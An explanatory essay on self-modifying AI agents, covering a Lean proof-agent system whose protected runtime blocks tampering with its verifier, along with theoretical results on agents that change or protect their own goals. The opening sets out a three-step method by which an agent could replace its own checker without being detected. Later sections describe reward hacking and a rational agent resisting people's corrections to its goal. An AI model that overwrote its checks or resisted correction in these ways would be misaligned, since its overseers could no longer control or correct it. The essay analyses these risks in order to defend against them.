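An agent that can write to its own checker can replace it while continuing to work. Zhang and colleagues describe three steps by which a program can replace the part that makes its changes. The program stores the new part as inactive data, redirects control to it, and overwrites the old part. Every intermediate version works, so a test that only checks whether the agent runs won't detect the replacement. If the new part contains a weaker checker, the old checker can no longer prevent later changes.

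The agents in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* can't change their verifier or their goal as long as the boundary around them holds. They may rewrite their prompts, their tools and the code that proposes changes, but not the runtime, which controls Lean, the scoring, the rules for updating the benchmark and the checks on the agents' records.

For each problem, an agent returns a proof and a record of the intermediate claims it used. The runtime ignores the agent's own report of success and decides whether the proof counts:

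1. It runs the agent in a separate process on a copy of its files, and reverts or rejects any change it detects to the protected files.
2. It rejects proofs that contain top-level Lean commands, which an agent could use to substitute a different theorem.
3. It rejects the commands "sorry" and "admit", which would let Lean accept an unfinished proof.
4. It combines the proof with the original statement of the theorem and checks them in a trusted copy of Lean.

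The agents also influence which problems come next. The best agent's results can trigger an update that removes up to six problems that every agent in that generation has solved. The runtime replaces the removed problems with harder ones if the best agent solves at least 70 per cent of the problems at that level, and otherwise with others of similar difficulty. The test of a correct proof never changes. By contrast, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, another system from 2026, lets its evaluators change with its agents. It was designed for tasks that may have no fixed right answer.

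The starting Lean agent made a single attempt at each proof. After 15 generations using the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the experimenters tested selected agents on 244 problems that had played no part in the search:

| Agent | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 12.7% (31) |
| Best tested agent from the fixed benchmark | 32.0% (78) |
| Best tested agent from the changing benchmark | 45.1% (110) |

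The proofs are real, but the evidence that changing the benchmark helped is weaker. Each method had only one run. The experimenters tested nine agents from the changing benchmark and only two from the fixed one, then compared the best of each, which gave the changing benchmark more chances at a lucky score.

Much of the improvement came from retrying. The best agents wrote a complete proof, read Lean's error messages and tried to fix the mistakes. They also checked that the lemmas they wanted to use existed, since the model often invented names. More attempts didn't always help, because the prompts grew longer and some model calls failed or ran out of time. One version that allowed 20 to 25 attempts solved only three of 76 problems. The best agent scored 45.1 per cent, far below the 99.2 per cent scored on the same benchmark by Goedel-Architect, which uses a hand-designed method and a different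 model.

### What a fixed checker gives up

The fixed runtime sometimes blocks useful changes along with dangerous ones. One agent built a lemma index that needed to start another program. The runtime forbids this, so the agent crashed on almost every problem. Its successor removed the index. Someone outside the system could relax such a rule, but would then have to check what else the change allowed.

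The designers also give up any improvements the agent could make to its own verifier. If the agent finds a faster checker or a useful new axiom, people have to decide whether to install it. For a faster checker, they could require a proof that it accepts only proofs the old one accepts. An axiom that allows proofs the old checker would reject would need a different kind of justification.

A yes-or-no verdict on the final proof may not give the agent enough guidance. Several Lean agents began to split theorems into smaller parts and proved some of the parts, but they often failed to combine them into a complete proof and so received no credit. The search then favoured agents that repaired whole proofs. Rewarding verified intermediate steps might have led to a better method, but agents could then collect rewards for easy steps that didn't help prove the theorem.

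The trusted core can also be larger than it appears. Some of the evolved agents use "native_decide", a Lean command that proves a statement by compiling and running a program. Anyone who accepts such a proof must trust Lean's compiler as well as the small part of Lean that normally checks proofs. The core also includes the operating system and whatever protects the runtime's files. A reviewer should count all these parts before relying on the guarantee.

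This arrangement works well for theorems because a fixed checker can verify a proof. Medical advice has no equally reliable external test. Designers can prevent an agent from changing its scoring program, but the agent may still find bad advice that scores well.

### When an agent has a reason to keep its goal

An agent that can change its goal could make that goal trivial to achieve. Suppose a route planner's utility is 1 divided by the length of its trip in kilometres. It could look for shorter trips, or it could replace this utility function with one that always returns 1.

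Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter showed in 2016 that the outcome depends on how the agent evaluates the change. Suppose the unchanged planner would find a 10-kilometre trip. After the change, it would have no reason to look for a short trip and would return one of 40 kilometres. There are three ways it could compare these futures:

| How the planner judges the future | Keep the goal | Change the goal | Choice |
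|---|---|---|---|
| By whatever goal it will have then | 0.1 | 1 | Change |
| By its present goal, but without foreseeing that its behaviour will change | 0.1 | 0.1 | No preference |
| By its present goal, foreseeing the change in behaviour | 0.1 | 0.025 | Keep |

If the planner judges the future by its future goal, it changes its goal because it will then be perfectly satisfied with any trip. If it judges by its present goal but wrongly expects to keep looking for short trips after the change, it sees no difference between changing its goal and keeping it, so it may change it by accident. Only a planner that judges by its present goal and foresees how the change would affect its later choices recognizes that it would end up with a worse trip.

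Everitt and colleagues proved that a perfectly rational agent of this last kind makes only harmless self-modifications, meaning that its resulting behaviour is as good by its original utility function as if it had not modified itself. The theorem also requires that a modification affect the environment and the utility only through the agent's later actions.

That condition can fail when other people care about the agent's goal. For example, a mapping company might offer better road data only to planners that adopt a second goal, such as sending drivers past certain shops. If the data shortened trips enough to outweigh the detours, a planner that judged the offer only by its present goal would have a reason to accept. Demski and colleagues' assumption that utility depends only on outward behaviour excludes such cases too.

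"Harmless" here means harmless according to the agent's original goal. If that goal leaves out people's privacy, a perfectly rational agent has a reason to keep leaving it out, and may have a reason to resist people who try to correct the omission. Demski and colleagues treat this as a separate question of trust, and say the AI should be content to let people modify it. An agent that trusts its own successors won't necessarily trust its users to modify it.

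### When the agent is only nearly rational

In 2020 Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak showed that the 2016 result doesn't extend to agents with bounded rationality. Even an agent that always chooses a nearly optimal action can modify itself in a way that does exponentially growing harm over time.

This can happen when an agent gives less weight to later rewards. Suppose a planner can earn a reward of up to 1 at each step, and a reward one step later counts for 0.9 times as much. A perfect future is then worth

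$$1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots = 10.$$

Suppose the planner accepts any choice that is within 0.1 of the best total, which is a loss of only 1 per cent. It considers changing its goal so that it works perfectly for the next 44 steps and earns nothing afterwards. The present value of the lost rewards is

$$\frac{0.9^{44}}{1 - 0.9} \approx 0.097,$$

so the planner may accept. After 44 steps, the loss is no longer far in the future. The planner is about to lose the whole value of 10, more than 100 times the loss it originally accepted.

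Without self-modification, the planner would reconsider at each step and have to choose something within 0.1 of the best total available at that point. Changing its goal removes this protection. The later version doesn't optimize for the original rewards, so it has no reason to correct the mistake. The original planner can predict this and still accept the change, because the present value of the loss is within its tolerance.

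Tětek and colleagues also examined agents with a slightly wrong goal, inaccurate beliefs about the environment or the wrong weight on future rewards. If such an agent otherwise chooses perfectly, the resulting misalignment doesn't grow over time, even as the agent modifies itself. A planner that slightly overvalues motorways, for example, will go on overvaluing them by the same amount, which is still a problem for its users.

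These results show what can happen in a mathematical model, so they don't predict how often a real agent would damage its goal. But they do show that a small loss at the time of a change is poor evidence that the change is safe. A reviewer also needs to know what the new version will value later and whether anyone can still restore the old goal. If an outside system restored the planner's original goal every ten steps, the planner could no longer lock in a loss that begins at step 44.
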